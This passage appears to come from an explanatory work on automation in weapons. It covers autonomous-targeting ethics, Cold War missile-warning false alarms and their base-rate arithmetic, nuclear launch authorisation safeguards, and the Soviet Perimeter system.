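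This answer is only partly convincing, since soldiers can also kill on a whim. Their point about scale is stronger. If an army can find and attack every lawful target, deaths that used to depend on a soldier's willingness to fire could become automatic. They concede that a great reduction in suffering might outweigh their objection, and that engineers might build a machine that holds back in some lawful cases. A commander can already write targeting rules stricter than the law, but nobody would have thought to write one that spares a soldier holding up his trousers.

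The philosopher Robert Sparrow reaches a similar position for a different reason. In *Robots and respect*, he accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but he thinks such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity. He adds that the strongest form of this argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. The objection is weaker if the robot is only a commander's tool.

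A weapon can allow the mercy Orwell showed while preventing some of the crimes Heller describes. If it has both fixed prohibitions and an authorisation step, its operator can refuse a lawful attack but cannot use the weapon for a forbidden one. This works only where software can recognise that an attack is forbidden, and the operator may have other weapons.

### Prohibitions and permissions

A rule that works well as a prohibition can be dangerous when a programmer turns it round into a permission.

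| As a prohibition | Turned into a permission | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire at anyone with raised hands | Fire at any enemy soldier whose hands are down | An unconscious soldier cannot raise his hands |
| Do not strike a listed hospital | Strike any building that is not on the list | The list is incomplete |
| Do not strike if the estimate exceeds the limit | Strike if the estimate is below the limit | The military advantage may be trivial |
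| Cancel if civilians appear | Strike if no civilians appear | People indoors do not show on camera |

To stop an unlawful attack, the software needs to detect only one reason against it. To permit an attack correctly, it has to get every test right. Suppose there are ten tests, and the software is right on each 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

It gets at least one of them wrong in about one case in ten. Some of those errors only stop a lawful attack, but others allow an unlawful one.

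Hard-coding therefore suits bans on attacking listed places, people who show a recognised sign of surrender, and targets outside a set area. It also suits casualty limits and orders to cancel an attack. These restrictions can do harm when holding fire is dangerous, as it is for a ship under missile attack. Hard-coding suits permissions to attack only where the target is military by nature and no civilians are present, as with an incoming missile over open sea. The farmer, the surrendering soldier and the bridge do not meet those conditions. For the bridge, software can estimate the casualties and enforce a limit, but a commander still has to decide whether stopping the battalion is worth the refugees' lives.

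## Missile warning and its false alarms

An officer in a missile warning centre cannot see the missiles and depends on distant sensors and computer displays, whereas a commander deciding whether to bomb a bridge can often get another look at it. A government that plans to launch on warning fires its own nuclear missiles after its sensors indicate an attack but before the attack lands, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Both Cold War powers put several decision points between an alarm and a launch order, and enough records of false alarms are now public to examine how those decision points worked.

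### From heat and radar echoes to an alarm

A missile gives off intense heat from its engine as it climbs. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, explains that American satellites detect this heat and computers compare it with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches. Other events on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. If engineers make the system less sensitive, it raises fewer false alarms but may miss a launch.

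Minutes later, ground radars detect the missile itself, and computers estimate where it could land. The warning system uses both heat and radio reflection because something that imitates one is unlikely to imitate the other.

In 1980 missile-warning data went to four American command posts. The main one was NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado. The others were the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and that centre's backup in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which passed its results to the other three.

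A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning, and the older northern radars gave about 15. An earlier radar system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off the coast.

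### Conferences and confidence levels

When a satellite detects a foreign launch, the Pentagon's command centre starts a "missile display conference" with NORAD and SAC, and NORAD's duty director tells the others whether the missile threatens North America, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, more senior officers join a threat assessment conference. The President joins only at the third level. Hart and Goldwater give these counts for January 1979 to June 1980:

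| Conference | Who takes part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 |

Duty officers held nearly seven routine conferences a day and considered a possible threat about twice a week. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. However, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, puts the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

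Some of these conferences concerned real missiles. In one, the area where two Soviet missiles might land included the tip of Oregon, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. Officers closed the conference five minutes later, once they had determined that both impact points were in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

During a conference, NORAD states how confident it is that the threat is real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) distinguishes "system confidence", which apparently concerns the equipment, from "NORAD confidence", which is the command's overall judgement. "No confidence" means that NORAD does not believe the warning. These levels are officers' judgements, not calculated probabilities, though someone hearing them by telephone could mistake them for measurements.

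The Soviet procedure is less well documented. A duty officer at the satellite centre assessed each alarm and reported it upwards. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, counts at least three levels of assessment and decision above the command centre of the army that operated the satellites. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would have decided to use nuclear weapons without confirmation from several sources, such as radars, satellites and intelligence reports.

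### The Moon, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported them as a massive Soviet attack, with a certainty of 99.9 per cent, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015).

Radar software works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and the computer can match the echo to a later pulse, which makes the object seem much closer. Suppose that the radar can measure distances only up to 6,000 kilometres and the Moon is 386,000 kilometres away. The computer in effect subtracts 6,000 as often as it can:

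386,000 − 64 × 6,000 = 2,000 kilometres

The 99.9 per cent figure could only account for errors the designers had thought of, which evidently did not include this one.

Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on runways while someone read the signals over the telephone to an engineer at home in bed. According to *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, from the popular history site Today I Found Out, Roy Slemon, a senior officer at NORAD, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and called off the alert on hearing that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. Retellings may have embellished the dialogue, but Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

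Judging the warning was part of Slemon's job, so he did not break a rule. But he had no satellites to check the radar against, so he had to reason about what the Soviet government would do.

### Exercise data, 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, American screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that they looked like an all-out attack on US command centres, bombers and missiles. The cause was a test scenario that had reached the live warning system. The same data appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, so nobody could dismiss it as one faulty screen.

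Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software on its computers, and the simulated attack moved to the live display in a way nobody could reproduce. Even after a long investigation, NORAD's commander was unsure whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but was refused for "lack of funds". GAO reports that NORAD got a separate $16 million test centre after the alarm.

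Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, though the President was not on board. Missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A declassified memo published by the National Security Archive concludes that the staff "properly initiated" these steps because they could not immediately recognise the attack as false. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false. The two accounts could both be true, but the officers had a reason to play down the alarm.

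The sensors exposed the error. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellites had not confirmed any missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. By that estimate, eight minutes was slow, even though the check worked.

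### A chip worth 46 cents, 1980

At 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon 200. SAC called NORAD, which saw no missiles. Within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to start their engines, a precaution it took even for warnings it knew were doubtful.

*False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from the Defense Secretary to President Carter, gives a timeline of increasingly odd warnings. After six minutes, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

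NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in a device that prepared outgoing messages, so the false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own screens, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

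Officers doubted the warning within minutes. Satellites and radars showed nothing, and the warning's numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the procedure for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. Although everyone involved followed the rules, the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

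Engineers added software to catch the error. On 6 June, NORAD recreated the conditions to find the fault. The 2s returned, the new software did not catch them immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the line checks and added a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, in most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

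The best-known story about these alarms comes from a memoir by former Defense Secretary Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive. Gates writes that a call woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. with news of 250 missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the President, a third call told him the alarm was false. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits the 1980 alarm, in which a faulty chip produced 2s, better than the 1979 alarm, in which 1,400 missiles were displayed. However, the chip fault does not explain the 250 in the first call.

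### Petrov's judgement, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported one American missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite centre near Moscow, judged the alarm to be false. Investigators later traced it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made it look like missile launches. Engineers corrected the problem by checking the data against data from a satellite in a different orbit.

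Petrov gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He had learned that an American attack would involve a huge number of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense. He did not fully trust the new system, and the warning had passed its 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast. Ground radars also detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would still have been beyond the horizon, where those radars could not detect them.

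Accounts differ on whether Petrov broke the rules. In some, he disobeyed a requirement to pass on the warning, while in others he reported the alarm to his superiors as false, which would have been part of his job. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, was reportedly the first to hear Petrov's report and called his actions correct. Petrov remembered being praised by Votintsev, but also being reprimanded for not recording the incident in the log. He said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack.

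Specialists also disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have retaliated. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought they would have, given a couple of minutes and a report of an attack. Podvig thinks they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If Podvig is right, Petrov was one safeguard among several. The timing still made a mistake more likely, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and relations with the United States were terrible.

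### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. The large multi-stage rocket looked to a Russian radar crew like a missile from an American submarine. A missile from that area could have reached Moscow in roughly ten minutes. Even a single missile could plausibly have begun an attack, since a nuclear explosion high above Russia might blind its radars before a larger strike.

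Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The crew reported the rocket, as it was supposed to, and the alarm went far enough up the chain of command to activate the briefcase that linked President Boris Yeltsin to his nuclear commanders. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. The evidence comes largely from his remarks and later interviews, so it is hard to tell how close he came to a decision. No one had to defy procedure to end the alarm, but a telephone call to the radar crew the day before could have prevented it.

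### How likely an alarm is to be real

The rarity of real targets, which made even a low error rate dangerous for the Patriot batteries of 2003, is far more extreme in missile warning. Suppose that a real attack happens on average once a century, or 0.01 times a year, and that one sensor system raises three false alarms a year. If the system never misses an attack, the chance that an alarm is real is:

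0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 3) ≈ 0.0033, or about 0.3 per cent

Three false alarms a year is a realistic figure, since NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications might send a false message two or three times a year. Nobody can measure the attack rate, assumed here to be 0.01 a year, but even at 0.1 a year only 3 per cent of alarms would be real.

An officer who dismissed every such alarm would therefore be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would miss a real attack. The Defense Secretary told Carter in 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the crews on duty on 3 June could have handled a real attack that began while the stray numbers were appearing.

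A second sensor helps enormously if its errors are independent. Let both sensors raise three false alarms a year, and count a warning only if their alarms come within ten minutes of each other. Either can come first, so each false alarm has a window of 20 minutes in which the other sensor could match it by chance. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the number of false joint alarms a year is:

3 × 3 × 20 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 0.00034

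That is about one in 2,900 years. The chance that a joint alarm is real becomes:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.00034) ≈ 0.97, or 97 per cent

Requiring two sensors to confirm an attack increases the risk of missing one. If each sensor detects 90 per cent of attacks, independently of the other, both detect only 81 per cent. A missile launched from a submarine might also land before the second sensor could confirm it.

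### When both sensors share a cause

The 97 per cent depends on the word "independent". Suppose that one component, such as the computer that processes data from both sensors, occasionally produces a false alarm on both at once. Those alarms come on top of the chance matches:

| False alarms from the shared cause | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One in 1,000 years | 88% |
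| One in 100 years | 49% |
| One in 10 years | 9% |
| One a year | 1% |

A fault that affects both sensors once a decade removes most of the benefit of the second sensor. If such faults occur once a year, two sensors are barely better than one.

The 1979 test scenario was a shared cause of this kind. It put the same attack on screens at several command posts, so an officer who called another post for confirmation would have been told that the missiles were on its screens too. Only data from the satellites and radars that had not yet passed through the faulty step could provide an independent check. The faulty chip in 1980 was easier to catch because it sent different numbers to different posts.

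A similar mistake occurred on 5 March 1980, four months after the exercise alarm. A test of a new radar used simulated missiles, and the system classified one of them as a real target. NORAD convened a missile display conference within a minute, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The false target did not count as valid data because the radar was not yet in service, but tests and warnings were still not fully separated.

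### Safeguards or luck

None of the five alarms led to a nuclear launch. They differed in how much time a real attack would have left for a response and in what revealed the error.

| Alarm | Warning time if the attack had been real | What exposed the error | Followed procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | About 15 minutes | Khrushchev was in New York | Yes, as far as is known |
| Exercise data, 1979 | Up to 30 minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Yes |
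| Faulty chip, 1980 | As little as 3 to 7 minutes for submarine missiles | No sensor data, and numbers that made no sense | Yes |
| Sunlight, 1983 | Up to 30 minutes | Petrov's doubts, then no missiles on radar | Disputed |
| Research rocket, 1995 | About 10 minutes | Its path led away from Russia | Yes |

American officials have taken the record as proof that the safeguards work. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo on how to answer questions about the alarms, Defense Secretary Brown (1980) told President Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alarm and that there was "no chance" of an irreversible step. In his own assessment a few days earlier, Brown had called the situation "very serious".

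Hart and Goldwater had less reason to protect the Pentagon, and they also denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war in June 1980. In their account, the machines produced false information, people assessed it correctly, and it was sensible to start the bombers' engines so that the planes would not be destroyed on the ground. An attack would have required many further steps, all under senior leaders' control. Huessy uses their report to reject claims that such alarms nearly caused a war in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, a column on the debate over land-based missiles.

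Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, disagrees in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the National Security Archive summarises. He regards the alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems will keep producing in ways nobody predicts. He argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator, and so avoided asking why the design let such small faults reach the bomber crews, and that the same alarms could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

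A false alarm could coincide with a missile test by chance. Brown mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. If they come at random, the chance that one occurs during a particular half-hour alarm is about 0.3 per cent. With three such alarms a year over 40 years, the chance of at least one overlap is about 31 per cent. Most test missiles flew in harmless directions, so an overlap would usually have caused only a few more minutes of confusion.

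False alarms are more dangerous in a crisis. If leaders believe that an attack has become as likely as once a year, their estimate of the chance that a single-sensor alarm is real should rise from 0.3 to 25 per cent. Officers would be right to take the alarm more seriously, even though the sensor would be no more reliable. The arguments that exposed some past errors would also be weaker, because Khrushchev could have been at home, and an enemy trying to kill the Soviet leadership might well have started with five missiles.

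Sagan's critics can rightly reply that a crisis would also bring more senior people and more intelligence to the decision. But those people would have the same few minutes, and the bombers and missiles would already be at higher readiness.

The number of survived alarms is weak evidence of how likely such an alarm is to lead to war. If each of the five had carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all five would still have been 59 per cent. The thousands of routine conferences are good evidence that duty officers can dismiss ordinary detections, but they did not test how a president would respond to a convincing alarm.

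In 1979 and 1980, the check that worked was a safeguard designers had built in, a direct view of the sensors. Luck mattered more in 1960 and 1983, when the officers had to guess what the enemy would do, and in the timing of all the American alarms. The institutions also learned slowly. Software testing on the live system continued until an alarm forced a change, and the first repair in June 1980 failed within three days. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the earlier alarms had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the same testimony, adds that false events had not stopped.

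### Learned components in missile warning

The American warning system was heavily automated long before machine learning. Most of what armed forces have added since then is secret. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (SAC's successor), said that AI could help people handle information faster but must never make decisions for them. Public information from 2025 and 2026 does not show whether any nuclear power uses a learned component to issue missile warnings or set their confidence levels, or how often such a component would be wrong. Statements that people remain in charge of launches do not rule out its use, because the software could still shape what those people see.

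A classifier trained on years of satellite images might distinguish sunlit clouds from a missile's exhaust better than a fixed threshold can. It could also check a launch against published notices of research flights, but it could not have used the Norwegian notice unless someone had entered it.

Engineers have records of many test launches but none of a large nuclear attack, so they would have to train a classifier on simulated attacks. The classifier might then learn to recognise features specific to the simulations. In November 1979 that would have made it more confident that an attack was under way, since the data on the screens were a simulated attack. The classifier could also give a false impression of precision, as the Thule radar did with its figure of 99.9 per cent certainty.

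Using one model to read both the satellite and the radar data would be riskier still. Suppose the model cut each sensor's false alarms from three a year to 0.3. An alarm from one sensor would then be real about 3 per cent of the time, up from 0.3 per cent. A joint alarm would almost certainly be real if the model never made a mistake that affected both sensors, but if it made one such mistake every ten years, only about 9 per cent of joint alarms would be real. The figure for two less accurate sensors with no shared source of error is 97 per cent. A safer design would use separate models for the satellites and the radars, trained by different teams on different data, and would keep sending the original sensor readings directly to the officers.

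## Authorising and blocking a nuclear launch

If an alarm passes every check in the warning system, it reaches the President, the only American who can order a nuclear attack. The President doesn't need anyone's consent, including that of Congress or the Secretary of Defense. Officers in the warning centres try to establish whether an attack is real, but the officers who handle a launch order only have to confirm that the order is authentic.

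### From the President to the silo

A military aide who stays near the President carries a briefcase, known as the "football", with the attack options. The President carries a card of identification codes. In an emergency, the President would normally talk to advisers over a secure line before choosing an option, though no rule requires this consultation. An officer at the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge, such as two letters, and the President replies with the matching letters from the card.

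This shows that the caller has the right card, but a President without the card cannot easily prove their identity. General Hugh Shelton, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his memoirs that President Clinton's codes were missing for months around 2000.

The command centre then sends a coded message. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command expert who was a missile launch officer in the 1970s, put its length at about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, a code that proves its origin and another that unlocks the missiles. Two officers in each underground launch centre decode it separately. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its code with the one in the message. If the codes match, they enter the plan and the unlocking code, and turn their launch switches together. The switches are placed so that one person cannot operate them all.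 Blair estimated that land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the President's order.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule applies to the crews and to the officers who prepare the launch message, but not to the President.

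### Votes from separate launch centres

A further safeguard protects against two officers who conspire. A squadron of American land-based Minuteman missiles has 50 silos and five launch centres several kilometres apart. When a crew turns its switches, its centre sends a signal called a vote. The missiles launch when votes from two centres arrive.

The number of votes is a compromise. Suppose that an attack knocks out each centre with the same probability, independently of the others, and that every surviving crew obeys.

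| Votes needed | Launch succeeds if each centre has a 10% chance of being out | Launch succeeds if each has a 50% chance | Crews that must refuse to stop a valid order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 97% | 5 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 81% | 4 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 50% | 3 |
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 1 |

Requiring two votes prevents one rogue crew from starting a war, and the order still has a good chance of getting through if half the centres are destroyed. Older descriptions of Minuteman also describe a provision for a squadron with only one surviving centre. That centre's vote starts a timer, and the missiles launch when the time runs out unless another centre cancels the launch.

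The last column is less reassuring, because crews who refuse a mad order out of conscience may not be able to stop it. If three of the five crews refuse, the other two can still launch all 50 missiles.

### Locks and safety devices

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The idea gained support after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and saw American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. Minuteman missiles have a related lock that blocks the launch command instead of the warhead's arming circuit.

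A six-digit code has a million combinations. A thief who could try one every five seconds would need about 58 days to try them all. Later locks therefore disable the weapon after a small number of wrong attempts. If the limit were ten (the real figure is secret), the thief's chance of success would be:

10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

Codes don't prevent accidental detonation in a fire or plane crash, where stray electricity might reach the detonators. Engineers therefore put the detonation circuit behind a barrier. A switch called a strong link lets power through only after it receives a particular pattern of 24 pulses. Each pulse is one of two kinds, so there are about 16.8 million possible patterns. A second strong link may require the acceleration of a missile flight. The circuit also includes a weak link, a part that fails in a fire before the strong links can, making the warhead a dud.

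Older weapons had weaker safeguards. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for weapon safety, concluded in 1969 that one low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

American designers still use a standard set by the Department of Defense in 1968, which requires the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash. For 4,000 weapons in normal conditions, the total risk must therefore be below four in a million. Nobody can confirm these probabilities by counting accidental explosions, so they depend on tests of the parts and on the assumption that the parts fail independently.

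All these devices serve the "never" half of what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the President orders their use and never otherwise. The same devices can block an ordered launch if a lock jams or a code fails to arrive during an attack. The armed forces, whose job is to carry out the order, have tended to worry more about "always".

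### The all-zero codes

Blair made the best-known accusation of this kind in 2004. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Defense Secretary, had pushed for the Minuteman locks, but Blair wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, disliked the locks and set every code to 00000000. According to Blair, this lasted until 1977, and crews had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that the dials showed only zeros. He said that McNamara was outraged when Blair told him about it decades later.

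In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, but Blair stood by his account.

Blair had used the checklist himself, and his story fits the command's priorities at the time. But he published it about 30 years after leaving the service, and most later versions trace back to him. The Air Force has better records and an obvious interest in the answer. A declassified checklist from the early 1970s would probably settle the matter. Even if Blair is right, the zeros removed only one barrier, the need for a code from outside, which was the whole purpose of the lock. An unauthorised launch would still have required crews in two centres to conspire, or a single crew to act without anyone stopping it in time.

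### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was President, Major Harold Hering, a decorated helicopter rescue pilot from the Vietnam War, was training to command a Minuteman crew. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president".

The Air Force removed Hering from training. He asked for other duties, but it began proceedings to discharge him for failing to show acceptable leadership. At his hearing, the Air Force argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge, and he later became a lorry driver and then a counsellor. General Russell Dougherty, who later headed Strategic Air Command, claimed that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to launch. Hering denied this and said he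 would have obeyed, but with a troubled conscience if nobody told him what checks existed on the President.

His question exposes the limit of each step in the sequence.

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| President's code card | The caller has the President's card | Whether the President is sober, sane or correctly informed |
| Crew's code comparison | The order came through the command system | Why the President gave it |
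| Two-person rule | Neither officer is acting alone | Whether both are obeying a mistaken order |
| Two votes | Crews in two centres accept the order | The same |
| Unlocking code | Someone with access to the code released it | The same |
| Strong links | The warhead has received the right signals and flown | Whether anyone should have launched it |

A President who believes a false alarm issues a perfectly genuine order, and every one of these safeguards then works to carry it out.

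The Air Force had a good reason not to put a check on launch orders in the launch centre. Two officers underground know far less about an attack than the President does. If each crew launched only when it agreed with the order, an enemy might gamble that many would refuse, and crews might refuse a justified order as easily as a mad one. But Hering's question remains unanswered, because there is no formal check higher up either.

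Some checks on a presidential launch order are informal. James Schlesinger, Nixon's last Defense Secretary, reportedly told commanders in 1974 to consult him before acting on an unusual nuclear order from the White House. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers must refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen if he told the President he was not ready to proceed, Kehler said he did not know exactly. An order can also be unwise without being illegal. An order to retaliate for an attack that the President sincerely but wrongly believes is real might look lawful to everyone in the chain of command.

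### The timetable of launch on warning

Under launch on warning, land-based missiles must be fired before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos, so this chain has a deadline. Every step, including the departing missiles' flight out of danger, has to fit within the 30 minutes that a missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States. The durations below are illustrative round figures, roughly in line with published estimates.

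| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 29 |
| Officers assess the warning | 3 | 26 |
| Officers reach and brief the President | 6 | 20 |
| Command centre prepares and sends the order | 3 | 17 |
| Crews check the order and launch | 2 | 15 |
| Missiles get clear of the silos | 5 | 10 |

The President has at most ten minutes to decide. A five-minute delay in waking the President and establishing a secure line would leave at most five, so Zbigniew Brzezinski's estimate of three to seven minutes is plausible. A missile from a submarine off the coast could land within 15 minutes, which is less time than the other steps take, even if the President decided instantly.

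Designers could shorten the assessment or the briefing, but those are the only steps in the table where people check for a false alarm. The rest of the time is spent transmitting and executing the order. After launch, nobody can recall a nuclear missile or order it to destroy itself.

Supporters argue that the option to launch before incoming missiles land deters attack, because an enemy gains little by striking silos it expects to be empty. Critics reply that the United States does not need to hurry, since its submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. The critics have the better case for the United States, which could lose every silo and still have hundreds of warheads. Their argument is weaker for a country whose submarines are few or easy to track.

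The Pentagon calls the US version "launch under attack". In 2013 President Obama told planners to reduce its role but kept the capability. Under Russia's published doctrine, reliable data on a ballistic-missile launch against the country is one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon says China is building a similar capability.

### Perimeter

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders faced the risk that accurate American submarine-launched missiles would kill them in Moscow before they could give any order. Their engineers built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to order retaliation after the leadership had died. Its best-documented part is a command rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a bomb and broadcasts launch orders to missiles across the country as it flies over. Engineers tested the rocket from 1979, and Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

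Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop Perimeter, described its logic as a series of conditions.

1. A senior official has switched the system on during a crisis. Otherwise it does nothing.
2. Sensors for ground shock, radiation and air pressure indicate that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet soil.
3. The communication links to the General Staff's war room are dead. If a link still works and some time passes without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down.
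4. If all links are dead, authority to launch passes to the people on duty in a protected bunker.

Perimeter's sensors detect explosions, so it is less prone to false alarms than a satellite that looks for heat, and sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it. But the sensors cannot identify who caused an explosion. If a Soviet warhead had accidentally detonated near Moscow during a crisis and cut the lines to the General Staff, the second and third conditions would both have been met without an American attack.

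Accounts differ most on the fourth step. In 1993 Blair said that the system, once activated, would signal the command rockets in response to the sensors and the broken links, and that many Russian missiles could then fire automatically. By 2007 he called the retaliation "semi-automatic". Yarynich says the system transfers authority to people, who then use it. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker who would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. He adds that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it as crazy.

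Former Soviet officials contradict each other too. In 1992 General Varfolomey Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch everything automatically. Viktor Surikov, a senior missile designer, said a year later that the leadership had rejected such a design on Korobushin's advice. The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union designed two systems, a fully automatic one that it never built and Perimeter, which has a crew. That fits Yarynich's and Hoffman's accounts and Blair's later wording. But Yarynich was one of Hoffman's main sources, so their accounts are not independent.

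It is also unclear whether the three officers were free to refuse. If their instructions were to launch whenever all the conditions were met, they would formally authorise the launch but function much like another relay in the system. Their instruments would be their only source of information about the war, and they would have reason to think that everyone who could advise them was dead. An officer might still hesitate, as Petrov did, and that possibility distinguishes the crewed system from the automatic one.

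Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to discourage launch on warning. A leader who receives a doubtful alarm must either launch and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing the chance to retaliate. A leader with Perimeter can switch it on and wait. If the alarm is false, there will be no nuclear explosions for the system to detect, so it will not launch. The argument is strong if the leader trusts the system and enough missiles would survive to receive its orders. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter American leaders, although it might have calmed Soviet ones.

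The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, was still in operation. On 1 August 2025, after former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand online, President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

When a part or a communications link fails, a fail-safe system does nothing and a fail-deadly system attacks. Most of the American launch sequence is fail-safe. If the message does not arrive, the codes do not match or a weak link melts, no warhead explodes. The drawback is that an enemy may prevent retaliation by destroying the command centres, much as jamming stops a fail-safe drone from attacking.

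A fully automatic Dead Hand would be fail-deadly, since silence from the leadership would help cause the attack. Perimeter, as Yarynich describes it, is only partly fail-deadly. Losing contact with the leadership has no effect while the system is off. If the system is on and its sensors have registered explosions, losing contact passes the launch decision to the crew in the bunker, who can still prevent the launch.

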